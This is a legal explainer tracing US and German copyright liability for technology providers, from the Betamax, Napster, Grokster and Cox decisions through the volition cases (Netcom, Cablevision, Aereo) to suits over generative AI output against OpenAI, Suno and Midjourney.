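The studios' predictions proved wrong. Worldwide revenue from home video passed worldwide box office revenue for American films in 1987, three years after the decision, according to figures Reese collects. In 1990 the major studios earned $3.3 billion from theaters and $5.1 billion from video sales and rentals. Yen reports that by 2003 home video, including DVDs, supplied about 60 percent of their revenue.

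These figures do not prove that home taping was harmless. The money came from prerecorded tapes and discs, which play-only machines could have played. The studios had never objected to recorders without a tuner, which could not tape broadcasts. Reese argues that few people would have bought a play-only machine in the late 1970s, and that the chance to tape television persuaded people to buy VCRs. Once enough homes had one, the studios had a market for their films. This seems plausible, though it rests on a guess about what people would have bought if they could not tape. A modest royalty might have let the same market develop while also paying the studios for home taping. But the figures do count heavily against the studios' original demand for an order stopping sales, which could have prevented their most profitable market from developing.

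Reese concludes that courts judge technologies too early, when copyright owners can point to existing infringement but the best lawful uses may not exist yet. Thomas Edison, for example, expected people to use the phonograph mainly for business dictation. Yen worries instead that a rule based only on what a product can do leaves out why a company made it and whether its benefits outweigh the infringement. Yen would borrow from negligence and product liability law and ask whether the maker had taken reasonable precautions in designing the product. That test would catch more careless designs, but a judge applying it in 1979 would have had to predict the video rental business.

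### What the rule covers

The staple article rule clearly protects a company that sells a general-purpose copying machine to the public, knows that some buyers will infringe and has nothing more to do with them. It does not protect the seller of a product with no substantial lawful use. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court made explicit that it also does not protect a seller who sets out to encourage infringement. Sony's advertisements for recording "favorite shows" and building a library could have raised this issue in the Betamax case, but the majority found no intentional inducement.

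The Court left unclear how much lawful use counts as "substantial." Stevens referred to "substantial" uses in some places and "commercially significant" uses in others, and declined to say how much was enough. He did not need to, because the Betamax was mainly used for time-shifting, which the Court held to be fair use. Blackmun conceded that, if that conclusion was correct, Sony would have been cleared under almost any test. The word "capable" therefore made the test broader than the case required, and later courts had to decide how much weight to give it.

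Lawyers also disagree about what the rule does. On the narrow reading, which Yen shares, it only prevents courts from inferring guilty knowledge from a product's design and sale. A company that learns of specific infringements can still be liable, and so can one that supervises infringers and profits from them. Reese reads the decision more broadly, as replacing the usual tests for companies that supply technology with both lawful and unlawful uses. The Ninth Circuit took a middle position in *Grokster*. *Nice Questions Unanswered* describes its ruling as protecting distributors of such technology unless they had specific knowledge of infringement. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox* has probably made this dispute less important, since knowledge alone no longer seems to be enough for contributory liability.

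The biggest gap in the decision concerns sellers who remain connected to their customers. Stevens distinguished the dance hall cases because Sony's contact with its customers ended with the sale. A recorder in someone's living room could not send information to Sony or be controlled by it. The decision therefore gives little guidance on a company that can see what its customers are copying and could stop them, or on one that keeps the recorder on its own premises and runs it for them. Napster relied on the Betamax case to defend its music-sharing service, but it was connected to its users whenever they searched for a song.

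## Why did Napster lose with the VCR maker's defense?

Napster, a start-up in San Mateo, California, gave away a program called MusicShare that let people copy music from one another's computers. In December 1999 a group of record companies sued it for contributory and vicarious infringement. They did not accuse it of copying songs itself, because the songs never passed through its computers. Napster argued that it was a mere conduit. It cited a new statute that shields companies carrying other people's data, and the staple article rule, which had let Sony sell VCRs because they had substantial lawful uses, even though some buyers infringed with them.

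### An index of other people's music

People who installed MusicShare chose which music files on their hard drives to share. When they logged on, the program sent the names of those files, but not the music, to one of about 150 servers that Napster ran. The servers indexed the names of the files that connected users were offering. Someone looking for a song typed its title or the artist, and a server compared those words with the file names and returned a list. When the person clicked on a file, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held it. The person's computer then connected to that one and copied the song directly.

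Napster made no copies, because the music stayed on users' computers. But its index was on its own servers, so it could look up what people were sharing and shut out the people who shared it.

### The safe harbor for carriers

In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which created several safe harbors, rules that shield an online company from copyright liability if it meets stated conditions. Section 512(a) covers a company that transmits, routes or provides connections for material through a system it controls or operates. Someone else must start the transmission. The company must handle it automatically and must not select the material or the recipients, keep a lasting copy or change the content.

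Napster argued that it met every condition of section 512(a), since users chose the songs and its servers responded automatically. FindLaw's *Napster's Side of the Story*, a defense of the company, points out that the section applies whatever the company knows about its users and however much control it has over them. A win on this argument would therefore have made nearly everything else in the lawsuit irrelevant.

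In May 2000 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000), denied Napster the safe harbor because nothing went "through" its system. Napster had stressed that songs traveled directly between users over the internet, which it did not control. It argued that the MusicShare program on each user's computer was part of its system, but Patel answered that a song would then go from one part of the system to another, still not through it. She found that the connection between users did not go through the system either, because Napster supplied only the address.

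FindLaw calls these grounds "fairly technical", and it does seem odd that Napster lost a carrier's protection because it was less involved in the transfer than a carrier would be. But Patel also relied on a congressional report that limited section 512(a) to companies acting as a "conduit" for other people's communications. An internet provider can carry data whatever it contains, but Napster had to organize songs by name so that people could find them. It advertised access to "millions of songs" without the trouble of searching page after page. Patel took this as close to an admission that searching was essential to the product, and she thought that section 512(d), the stricter safe harbor for directories and search engines, should govern that part of the service.

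Patel also doubted that Napster met a requirement common to all the safe harbors, that a company adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Napster did not tell users of its policy until February 2000, two months after the suit began. It blocked infringers' passwords but not their internet addresses, and the record companies' expert easily erased his old identity and signed up again. Napster did block the addresses of people who ran automated programs on the service, which weakened its claim that blocking addresses was not a reasonable way to keep infringers out.

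### Accepting the design, condemning the conduct

In July 2000 Patel ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the plaintiffs' music until the trial. Napster appealed, and in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) the Ninth Circuit upheld most of her reasoning but not her treatment of the Betamax case.

Napster could be secondarily liable only if its users were infringing, so it argued that they were making fair use of the music. It said that some were sampling songs before buying them and others were "space-shifting", or downloading music they already owned on CD. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. Betamax owners had watched their tapes at home, but anyone who listed a song on Napster offered it to millions of strangers. The record companies also had evidence of market harm, which the film studios had lacked. Their experts found that Napster had reduced CD sales among college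 students, and the companies had already spent heavily preparing to sell their own downloads.

Napster won the argument about its design under the staple article rule. Patel had found that the system had no commercially significant lawful uses. The appeals judges thought she had given too much weight to the system's current uses and had ignored what it was capable of. Its lawful uses included a program for new artists who wanted listeners to copy their work. The judges would not presume that Napster knew of infringement merely because people could use file-sharing technology to infringe.

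The Ninth Circuit distinguished the system's design from Napster's conduct in running it, and the evidence about that conduct hurt Napster. The Recording Industry Association of America had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said it had terminated the users who offered them, yet the songs were still available. Its co-founder Sean Parker had written about the need to stay ignorant of users' real names "since they are exchanging pirated music". The court concluded that an operator contributes to infringement if it learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it. An operator without such specific information is not liable just because its system allows people to exchange copyrighted work.

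Napster's index was the deciding factor under this test. Sony had no way to check what a particular Betamax owner had taped or to do anything about it, whereas Napster could search its index for a song title and bar whoever was offering the song.

The index also supported the second claim, vicarious liability. The Ninth Circuit held that the staple article rule did not apply to this claim. Napster had reserved the right to terminate any account for any reason. Infringing music attracted users, and Napster's future revenue depended on having more of them. The judges described the file names in the index as part of the "premises" that Napster could police. They acknowledged that this power was limited because users named their own files and sometimes misspelled the titles. But a song labeled too badly for Napster to find would also be hard for users to find.

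Napster asked the court to order a royalty instead of an injunction. Twenty years earlier the same appeals court had suggested a royalty for the Betamax, but these judges thought it would give Napster an "easy out". They told Patel to narrow her order so that Napster would be contributorily liable only for files it had reasonable notice of and failed to act on. Napster closed the service in 2001, before any trial.

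### Encryption as a way not to know

After the Napster ruling, engineers could see that a company might be safer if it knew less about what its users copied. Aimster, which John Deep ran, let people exchange files through instant-messaging services such as AOL's. Its software encrypted everything users sent one another. A central server still searched connected users' computers and matched requests to files, but Deep argued that encryption kept him from knowing which songs people copied.

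The record industry won an injunction that put Aimster out of business, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld it. Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster*, wrote that "[w]illful blindness is knowledge". In criminal law, a person who strongly suspects a crime and takes care not to learn the details is as guilty as one who knows them, and Posner saw no reason to treat copyright differently. He concluded that encryption can't protect a company that would otherwise be liable, but he did not condemn it in general. Encryption protects privacy, and AOL was testing an encrypted version of its own messaging service.

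Other evidence also counted against Aimster. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples of files to share. Its only income came from Club Aimster, which charged $4.95 a month for one-click downloads of the 40 songs that members shared most, all of them under copyright. Posner listed five lawful ways people might use the service, such as trading songs by new bands that wanted an audience, but Aimster had offered no evidence that anyone had ever used it in any of those ways.

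Posner disagreed with both sides about the Betamax case. Aimster argued that a single possible lawful use was enough for immunity. Posner compared the company to a massage parlor whose employees could give massages but in fact sell only sex. The industry argued that a service provider was liable as soon as it knew of infringement. Posner replied that a shop is not guilty of aiding prostitution just because it sells dresses to customers it knows are prostitutes. He also thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong to suggest in *Napster* that actual knowledge of specific infringing uses is enough. His reason was that Sony had escaped liability even though about a quarter of Betamax owners fast-forwarded through commercials, which he regarded as infringement. The comparison is imperfect, because Sony knew only that some customers did this, while Napster had a list of files.

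Instead of a knowledge test, Posner wanted courts to estimate how much of the use was lawful. If infringing uses were substantial, the provider would have to show that preventing them would be disproportionately expensive. This test is closer to Justice Blackmun's dissent in the Betamax case, which focused on how people used the product, than to the majority opinion, which focused on what the product could do. It also put the burden of proof on a company that had made its users' behavior invisible, which Posner called a "self-inflicted wound".

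### Software without an index

Two other companies, Grokster and StreamCast Networks, did without a central index. They gave away software that let users' computers search one another directly. On Grokster's network, some users' computers temporarily served as indexes for the others. In some versions of the network used by StreamCast's program, Morpheus, each computer passed a search along to the next. Neither the searches nor the songs went through either company's servers.

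People downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, and a study for the film studios and record companies that sued found that nearly 90 percent of the files on one network were copyrighted. The plaintiffs notified the two companies of eight million infringing files. The companies still won in the trial court and, in 2004, in the Ninth Circuit, because they had no actual knowledge of specific infringements when they could act on them and could not supervise users whose activity they could not see. Grokster's users were doing much the same thing as Napster's, but Grokster had designed its software so that it was not liable under the *Napster* test.

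The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Justice Souter's opinion in *Grokster* reads the Betamax decision as a limit on one kind of inference. A court may not presume that a seller intended infringement just because it designed or sold a product with substantial lawful uses, even if it knows that some buyers infringe. But a court may look at other evidence of what the seller intended, and in this case there was a lot:

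- StreamCast advertised to Napster's users. One proposed advertisement asked, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?"
- Grokster's name was apparently derived from Napster's, and it put codes on its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find Grokster.
- StreamCast's executives tracked how many songs by commercial artists were on its network and wanted more than its rivals had. Grokster sent users a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted music.
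- Both companies helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted movies.
- Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down an offer of help with monitoring and blocked the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network.
- Both companies sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so more infringement meant more revenue.
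- StreamCast's chief technology officer said that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity.

Souter gave these items different weights. Neither the advertising business nor the failure to filter would have proved unlawful intent by itself. Ordinary technical support did not count against the companies, but the Court treated their help with copyrighted movies as evidence of their message. The Court sent the case back instead of finding the companies liable because they had not yet been to trial, but Souter wrote that their unlawful objective was "unmistakable".

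The intent test covers companies that the *Napster* test missed, since a company can't hide its purpose by removing an index. But much of the evidence of intent came from internal emails and draft advertisements, so a more discreet company could distribute the same software, with the same effect on musicians, and leave nothing for a plaintiff to find. The Court accepted this limit because it did not want to discourage inventions with lawful uses.

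The justices also left the knowledge test in place. Souter declined to say how much lawful use would count as substantial. Justice Ginsburg, writing for three justices, thought the companies might also be liable simply for distributing software with too little lawful use. For the next two decades, lower courts kept holding companies liable when they knew about infringement and contributed to it.

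### Notices to an internet provider

Those courts eventually applied the knowledge test to an internet provider, Cox Communications, which carries all kinds of traffic for about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record labels hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing copyrighted music and traces them to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned subscribers, then suspended them, and considered ending their service after 13 notices. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the labels pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices.

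Congress wrote section 512(a) for carriers like Cox, but an earlier ruling had barred Cox from using that defense for the period in question. A jury found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable for willful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, nearly $100,000 per work. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed on vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. Subscribers paid the same fee whether they infringed or not. The court upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing, and it ordered a new trial on damages.

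In March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven, required proof that the provider intended infringement. A plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the provider induced infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. Thomas granted that suing individual file-sharers "does little to stem the tide", but he would not extend secondary liability beyond the Court's precedents, because Congress had never written it into the Copyright Act.

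The result was less controversial than the reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* agrees that Cox should have won but finds it striking that Thomas ignored decades of lower court decisions. *Observations on Cox v. Sony* notes that "tailored to infringement" seems to be a new phrase. Thomas took the idea from Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster*, which had only three votes in 2005. According to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026), the two routes to liability continue the Court's long effort to keep copyright in line with patent law, which has a statutory provision for each.

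### Sotomayor's narrower route

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to closing off every other form of liability. In her view, *Grokster* had expressly preserved rules that courts derive from the common law, including liability for aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer it from knowledge. In her example, a person who gives someone a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may be liable even if they did not want anyone to be shot.

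Cox did not know enough to support that inference. A notice identified only a connection, so Cox could not tell who in a household had copied the music, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. Some of its connections served universities, hospitals or smaller internet providers with thousands of customers. The labels had shown at most that Cox was indifferent. Sotomayor relied on two recent decisions that rejected similar claims, one against social media companies over terrorist propaganda and the other against gun makers whose weapons reached Mexican drug cartels.

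Napster would have fared worse than Cox under this approach. It had notice of particular files, its servers showed which accounts were offering them, and it connected the two users involved in each copy. The main uncertainty is whether knowing the infringers' user names would count as knowing who they were, since Napster had taken care not to learn their real names.

### Is the safe harbor still useful?

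The labels had warned that a ruling for Cox would make the safe harbor pointless. Congress protected internet providers if they terminated repeat infringers, and the labels argued that it would have had little reason to do so unless providers who failed to terminate them could be liable. Thomas answered that the 1998 act creates defenses and imposes no liability. Under the act, a provider's failure to qualify for a safe harbor must not count against its argument that its conduct was lawful.

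Sotomayor thought this destroyed the incentive Congress had created. An internet provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a customer whose last provider had cut them off after years of piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing under the rule Cox wanted. Sotomayor added that the safe harbor could not help the few companies that could still be liable, because a company that induces infringement or builds its service for infringement could hardly claim to have a reasonable policy against it.

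Thomas is more persuasive about the text, and Sotomayor about what Congress expected. Neither point settles what the law was in 1998. Sotomayor acknowledged that Congress did not know then how far secondary liability reached and may have wanted to protect providers in case courts went too far. The concession also probably overstates the loss, because Section 512 covers direct and vicarious infringement as well as contributory infringement, and the Court did not change the law on those two. But an ordinary internet provider, which makes no choices about content and charges everyone the same fee, now has little reason to terminate anyone's account for copyright infringement.

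### What remains of the *Napster* test

The Ninth Circuit had held Napster contributorily liable because it knew of specific infringing files and did not remove them. Thomas did not mention that case, but he rejected almost exactly that test when he wrote that a provider is not contributorily liable merely because it knows of infringement and does too little to stop it. A copyright owner could try to distinguish the cases, since Napster kept a catalog of the infringing files on its own servers while Cox only supplied a connection. That argument would be hard to make under Thomas's rule that intent can be shown in "only" two ways.

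Napster would probably still lose today, but on other grounds. The Court declined to hear the labels' appeal on vicarious liability, which does not require knowledge, so that part of the *Napster* ruling is untouched. The record companies could also try to prove inducement, because Napster promoted its service with screenshots that listed infringing songs. Aimster's tutorial would be stronger evidence of inducement. Without the tutorial, the industry would have a harder time against Aimster today, because Posner treated lawful uses as unproven, while Thomas asks only whether a service is capable of them.

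Lawyers are now applying *Cox* to generative AI. *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, says the ruling could affect AI services. Midjourney, which generates images from users' written prompts, relied on the ruling in asking a California federal court to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which concerned internet providers and still lets them claim that a company intentionally promoted infringement. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

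The studios are right that inducement survived, but they would need evidence like StreamCast's emails. Showing that an AI company knew what some users were making would no longer be enough. Vicarious liability may be the more promising claim. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers receives every prompt and can refuse some of them, so it has much more control than Cox had over its subscribers, and arguably more than Napster had over its index. The studios would still have to show that infringing images draw in paying customers.

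Under both theories, the user is the one who infringes. If the company itself makes the copy when its servers produce an image, the studios can sue for direct infringement, which requires neither inducement nor knowledge. Napster avoided that claim by leaving the songs on its users' computers, which a company cannot do if its own servers produce the copies.

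## Who makes the copy when a remote service does it automatically?

A company that stores or streams material for its customers can be sued for direct infringement because the copying happens on its machines. The copyright owner still has to show that the company, not the customer, did the copying. Since 1995, most American courts have looked in such cases for volitional conduct, meaning a choice by the company itself that is closely enough connected to the particular copy.

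### Eleven days on Netcom's computers

Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic of the church, posted passages by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide network of computers that passed messages to one another. Erlich dialed into a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users. Klemesrud's computer stored each message. Software then automatically copied it to the computers of Netcom, the bulletin board's internet provider, and from there it reached every other Usenet site within hours. Netcom kept messages for eleven days.

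The owners of Hubbard's copyrights asked Netcom to cut off Erlich's access. Netcom replied that it could not screen his posts in advance and that removing him would mean removing all of Klemesrud's users. The owners then sued Netcom and Klemesrud along with Erlich.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (Northern District of California, 1995), Judge Whyte accepted that Netcom's computers had held copies of Hubbard's work, but not that Netcom had made them. He compared Netcom, whose system treated every message alike, to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it. Copyright liability does not depend on intent, but Whyte thought it should still require "some element of volition or causation", which he found lacking when a third party merely used the company's system to create a copy.

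He also worried that if automatic storage counted as copying, as the owners argued, one post by Erlich would make every Usenet operator an infringer, because Netcom had done nothing that the others had not. Erlich could have reached the same readers through many other providers.

"Volition" is a confusing word for this requirement, because Netcom had chosen to run its system, though it had made no choice about Hubbard's text. Whyte reasoned that the owners' complaints did not make Netcom a copier, since whether a company has made a copy can't depend on whether somebody warned it. But the complaints mattered to the separate claim of contributory infringement. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), Erlich began posting in August 1994 and Netcom heard of the claim only in late December. Whyte left open whether Netcom had known in time to act, and Netcom settled.

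EFF's *Religious Tech. Ctr. v. Netcom On Line Communications Servs* reports that other courts widely followed the *Netcom* decision. The case was easy in one respect, because Netcom had no interest in Hubbard's writings and copied them only as a by-product of passing messages along.

### A video recorder at the cable company

In March 2006 Cablevision, a cable television operator, announced a video recorder that would store customers' recordings on the company's hard drives instead of in their homes. Customers would press "record" on an ordinary remote control. Cablevision split its stream of programming in two. One stream went to customers as usual. The other ran through temporary memory, and every tenth of a second a server checked whether anyone had asked to record what was passing. If so, the data moved to a part of a hard disk set aside for that customer, so two customers who recorded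 the same film would each have their own copy.

Film studios and television networks sued before the service started. They claimed only direct infringement, and Cablevision gave up any fair use defense, so the dispute over the recordings came down to who made them. The trial judge decided that Cablevision did, because it owned and ran the equipment, had a continuing relationship with its customers and chose what they could record. He compared the company to a copy shop that makes coursepacks for professors.

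In the Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), Judge Walker disagreed. He identified two choices behind each recording. Cablevision chose to build and run a system that existed only to make copies, and the customer chose to order a copy of a specific program. The person who presses the button on a VCR makes the copy, and Walker saw no reason to treat Cablevision's customers differently. He rejected the comparison with coursepacks because a copy shop's customer asks a human employee, who then decides to run the machine, whereas Cablevision's system carried out commands automatically. Cablevision chose the channels but had no control over which programs they showed or when, unlike a video-on-demand service, which picks the individual films.

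Cablevision itself did some of the copying, because programs flowed through the temporary memory whether or not anybody pressed "record". The court held that this did not count as making copies under the Copyright Act, because no piece of a program stayed in the memory for more than 1.2 seconds.

Walker added that contributory liability could still protect copyright owners, but it requires a direct infringer, and after the Betamax ruling on time-shifting, Cablevision's customers may not have been infringing at all. In *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, Goldman welcomed the end of an odd distinction between a recorder sold as a device and one offered as a service, but observed that the court had to override a lot of contrary precedent to reach that result.

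### One antenna for each subscriber

Copyright owners also control public performance, which includes transmitting a program "to the public". The networks argued that Cablevision infringed this right whenever it played a recording back. The court held that the playback was not public, because only one customer's equipment could play each transmission, as Filewrapper's *Second Circuit* (2008) explains.

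Aereo's service closely fit that ruling. For a monthly fee it let people watch broadcast television over the internet, a few seconds behind the live signal. When a subscriber picked a program, a server assigned that person one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse and tuned it to the station. Other equipment converted the signal and saved it in the subscriber's own folder. Once the folder held several seconds of the program, Aereo began streaming it. Two people watching the same program used two antennas and two copies. Aereo had no license from the broadcasters. They sued and lost in the Second Circuit, which relied on the Cablevision decision.

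The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment, like a home antenna and recorder, and that its subscribers did the performing. In the majority opinion, published by WIPO, Justice Breyer thought the Copyright Act did not clearly separate a performer from a supplier of equipment, so he turned to the history of cable television.

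Early cable companies put antennas on hills and ran cables from them to people's homes. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that these companies did not perform the broadcasts they relayed. It reasoned that "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." The companies carried whatever came in without editing it, so the Court grouped them with viewers, in effect treating them as conduits. Congress rejected both rulings in the Copyright Act of 1976. Under the act, both the broadcaster and the viewer perform, and so does a company that transmits a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". Congress also let cable companies retransmit broadcasts in return for compulsory fees.

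Breyer concluded that Aereo was doing what those cable companies had done. He acknowledged that a cable system sent out its signals constantly, whereas Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber chose a program. He gave this difference little weight because cable viewers had also chosen what to watch, by turning a knob, and neither subscribers nor broadcasters would notice it. He also rejected the argument that using a separate copy for each subscriber made the transmissions private. If it did, any cable company could install similar equipment and escape the copyright rules that Congress had written for it. He reasoned that someone who sends the same message to several friends in separate emails has still communicated it to all of them.

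The majority tried to keep its ruling narrow. It did not decide how the law applies to remote recorders or cloud storage, and Breyer acknowledged that in other cases the user's role in choosing the content might affect who performs.

### Scalia and the library card

Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have applied the volitional conduct requirement. He thought direct liability usually depends on who selects the copyrighted content. A copy shop that rents out photocopiers is not directly liable because it does not choose what its customers copy. Netflix also responds automatically to its customers, but it chooses the films on offer, which is a basis for direct liability. Scalia described Aereo as "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card". Subscribers could use its antennas to get whatever was on the air, and the system acted only when they made a request.

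He answered Breyer's comparison with the knob by arguing that the cable signals were already behind the television screen only because the cable company had put them there, while Aereo sent nothing ahead of time.

Scalia thought Aereo's business should not be allowed. The broadcasters still had claims for secondary liability and unlawful copying, and if those failed, Congress could close the loophole. He objected that the majority had replaced a clear rule with a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard whose limits nobody could state. If the standard covered only live television, Aereo might become lawful by making subscribers wait until each program ended.

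### Can one rule explain both cases?

A rule that the person who presses the button is the actor explains *Netcom* and Cablevision's victory but not Aereo's defeat, since Aereo's subscribers clicked on a program much as Cablevision's customers did. Scalia's rule doesn't explain the results either, because Aereo lost despite having less say over the content than Cablevision. Aereo relayed whatever local stations were broadcasting, whereas Cablevision had picked its channels and negotiated for them.

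*When the machine gets you in trouble*, a lawyer's essay from internetcases written after a 2026 appeals court ruling on an AI shopping agent, proposes looking at what the company built its system to do. Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a message server, but Aereo designed its whole system to retransmit broadcasts. This approach reflects the Aereo majority's concern. It fits Cablevision badly, though, because the Second Circuit accepted that the remote recorder existed only to produce copies and still ruled for the company.

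The better explanation is that the two cases concerned different acts. Congress wrote a broad definition of performing to reach companies that relay other people's programs, and under it a broadcaster, a cable company and a viewer can all perform the same show. The Copyright Act has no such definition of copying, so courts had to work out who had made a copy. The Second Circuit warned in 2008 that its answer about copying did not settle who was performing. Appeals courts in New York and California have kept the volitional conduct requirement since *Aereo*.

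Oddly, a company can therefore be a conduit when it records a program and an actor when it streams the recording a minute later. Breyer's reasoning about separate copies is also hard to reconcile with Cablevision's other victory, the ruling that its playback was private, though he declined to decide the question.

Licensing may have mattered too. Cablevision wanted to add a recorder to a paid service and already had agreements with the networks for the programs it carried, while Aereo had no agreements. Neither court gave this as its reason, but Breyer came close when he asked why cable companies could not use Aereo's method to free themselves from copyright restrictions.

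### Does volition need a mind?

*Minds, Machines, and the Law* (Chatterjee and Fromer, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show a problem with Judge Walker's distinction between a human employee and an automatic system. Suppose that clerks replaced all the computers on the internet, with instructions to copy each incoming message and pass it on. Under Walker's reasoning, the clerks would have volition, so their employers would be copying, even though the network would work exactly as it does now.

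Chatterjee and Fromer answer the problem with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. A mental state such as pain has a conscious side, which is how it feels, and a functional side, which is what it does, such as making a person pull away from a hot stove. Most philosophers agree that a machine could in principle have the functional side, even if it feels nothing. Chatterjee and Fromer argue that copyright law requires only the functional side. It already holds people liable for copying they were unaware of, as when the singer Michael Bolton was found liable for subconsciously copying an Isley Brothers song.

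Chatterjee and Fromer suggest that the relevant function may be the ability to examine a requested work, judge whether copyright is likely to cover it and decline to copy it. An office photocopier can't do this, but a program that finds songs on request could. If that program copied a protected song, the company that ran it would be directly liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee's acts. The program itself would not be liable. They also consider a more demanding version, in which the machine must be able to judge fair use. In 2019 they thought such a machine was far off, but today's chatbots make that less clear.

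The argument is convincing against the claim that a machine can never supply volition. It works less well as a test for liability because, as the two scholars acknowledge, a company that taught its system to recognize copyrighted work would expose itself to direct liability, while one that left its system indiscriminate would remain a conduit. Aimster used encryption because of a similar incentive not to know. Courts have also treated human involvement less consistently than the thought experiment implies. In 2004 the Fourth Circuit ruled for a company whose employees glanced at users' real estate photographs before posting them, because the look was too cursory to make the company directly liable.

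### Lyrics on request

Erlich supplied the text that Netcom's computers copied, and television networks supplied the programs that Cablevision recorded. A person who uses a generative AI model may supply only a short request. The protected work comes out of the model because the company trained the model on it.

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. With web search switched off, its lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and received recognizable passages. On November 11, 2025, Munich's regional court ruled mostly for GEMA. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found unlawful copies both in the model and in the answers. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI had argued that users were responsible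 for the answers because the answers could not exist without their input. The court replied that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this".

LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) explains that under German case law the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about, and that courts borrow the idea of control over the act from criminal law. The court found that OpenAI had this control because it had selected the training data, designed the models and operated them, while the lawyers' simple prompts had not dictated any content. Merely triggering the copying with a prompt did not make the user the copier, though the court added that control might pass to a user who provoked the output.

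Germany's highest civil court had treated users of online radio recorders as the makers of their own recordings, much as the Second Circuit treated Cablevision's customers. The Munich judges distinguished those services from OpenAI's models, which they said are not recording devices. The distinction is sound, because a recorder captures a program that somebody else is sending, whereas ChatGPT produced the lyrics from its own parameters.

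For some tests, GEMA's lawyers set up customized versions of the chatbot, with instructions describing it as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. OpenAI could fairly call that provocation, but the instructions contained no lyrics, so the words still had to come from the model. OpenAI's appeal was pending in Munich's higher regional court as of September 2026, according to a law firm's case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

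The same court went further in a case against Suno, whose AI model generates songs. GEMA's testers entered the original lyrics of well-known songs such as "Daddy Cool", with the title and a general style, and Suno's model returned similar music. They entered the same prompt up to 176 times for one song, and GEMA submitted the clearest results. Suno argued that GEMA had produced the songs itself. In July, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Suno responsible, because the prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm and repeating them did not steer the result. GEMA was suing over the music, and the testers had supplied only the words. The 176 attempts are better evidence of how often the model reproduces a song than of who copied it.

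### The question in American courts

Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the Munich judges also applied American law to the training. They concluded that Suno would be a direct infringer for the songs its model produced. American courts don't have to follow that view, and the ruling did not depend on it, because the judges treated the songs only as evidence of how Suno had used the originals in training.

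The Munich Regional Court I discussed American cases, but none of them had settled who copies when a model reproduces a work. The court read a March 2025 order in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic as leaving the point undecided. In two other 2025 rulings, on authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta, the judges had no infringing output before them. In the first, the judge remarked that the authors "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing text. In the Meta case, even prompts designed to extract the books had produced no more than 50 words. The film studios suing Midjourney do complain about its output, but the parties in that suit were still arguing over which claims could proceed.

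An AI company in these suits can compare itself to the owner of a photocopier, since nothing happens until the user enters a prompt, but the comparison is weak because a photocopier's user has to bring the original. The answer under Scalia's test is less certain because a user who asks for the lyrics of a named song has selected the work, while the company selected the training data, somewhat as Netflix selects its films. The company can reply that it gathered millions of works without choosing any one of them.

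The hardest case is a user who asks for a disco song and receives a close copy of one they have never heard. The user did not choose that song, and on a strict reading of *Netcom* the company did not choose it either. A court could then find that nobody had directly infringed, which would also defeat any claim of secondary liability. Judge Whyte did not face that problem when he excused Netcom, because Erlich could still be held liable for the copies.

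## Why are websites in the United States rarely liable for what users post?

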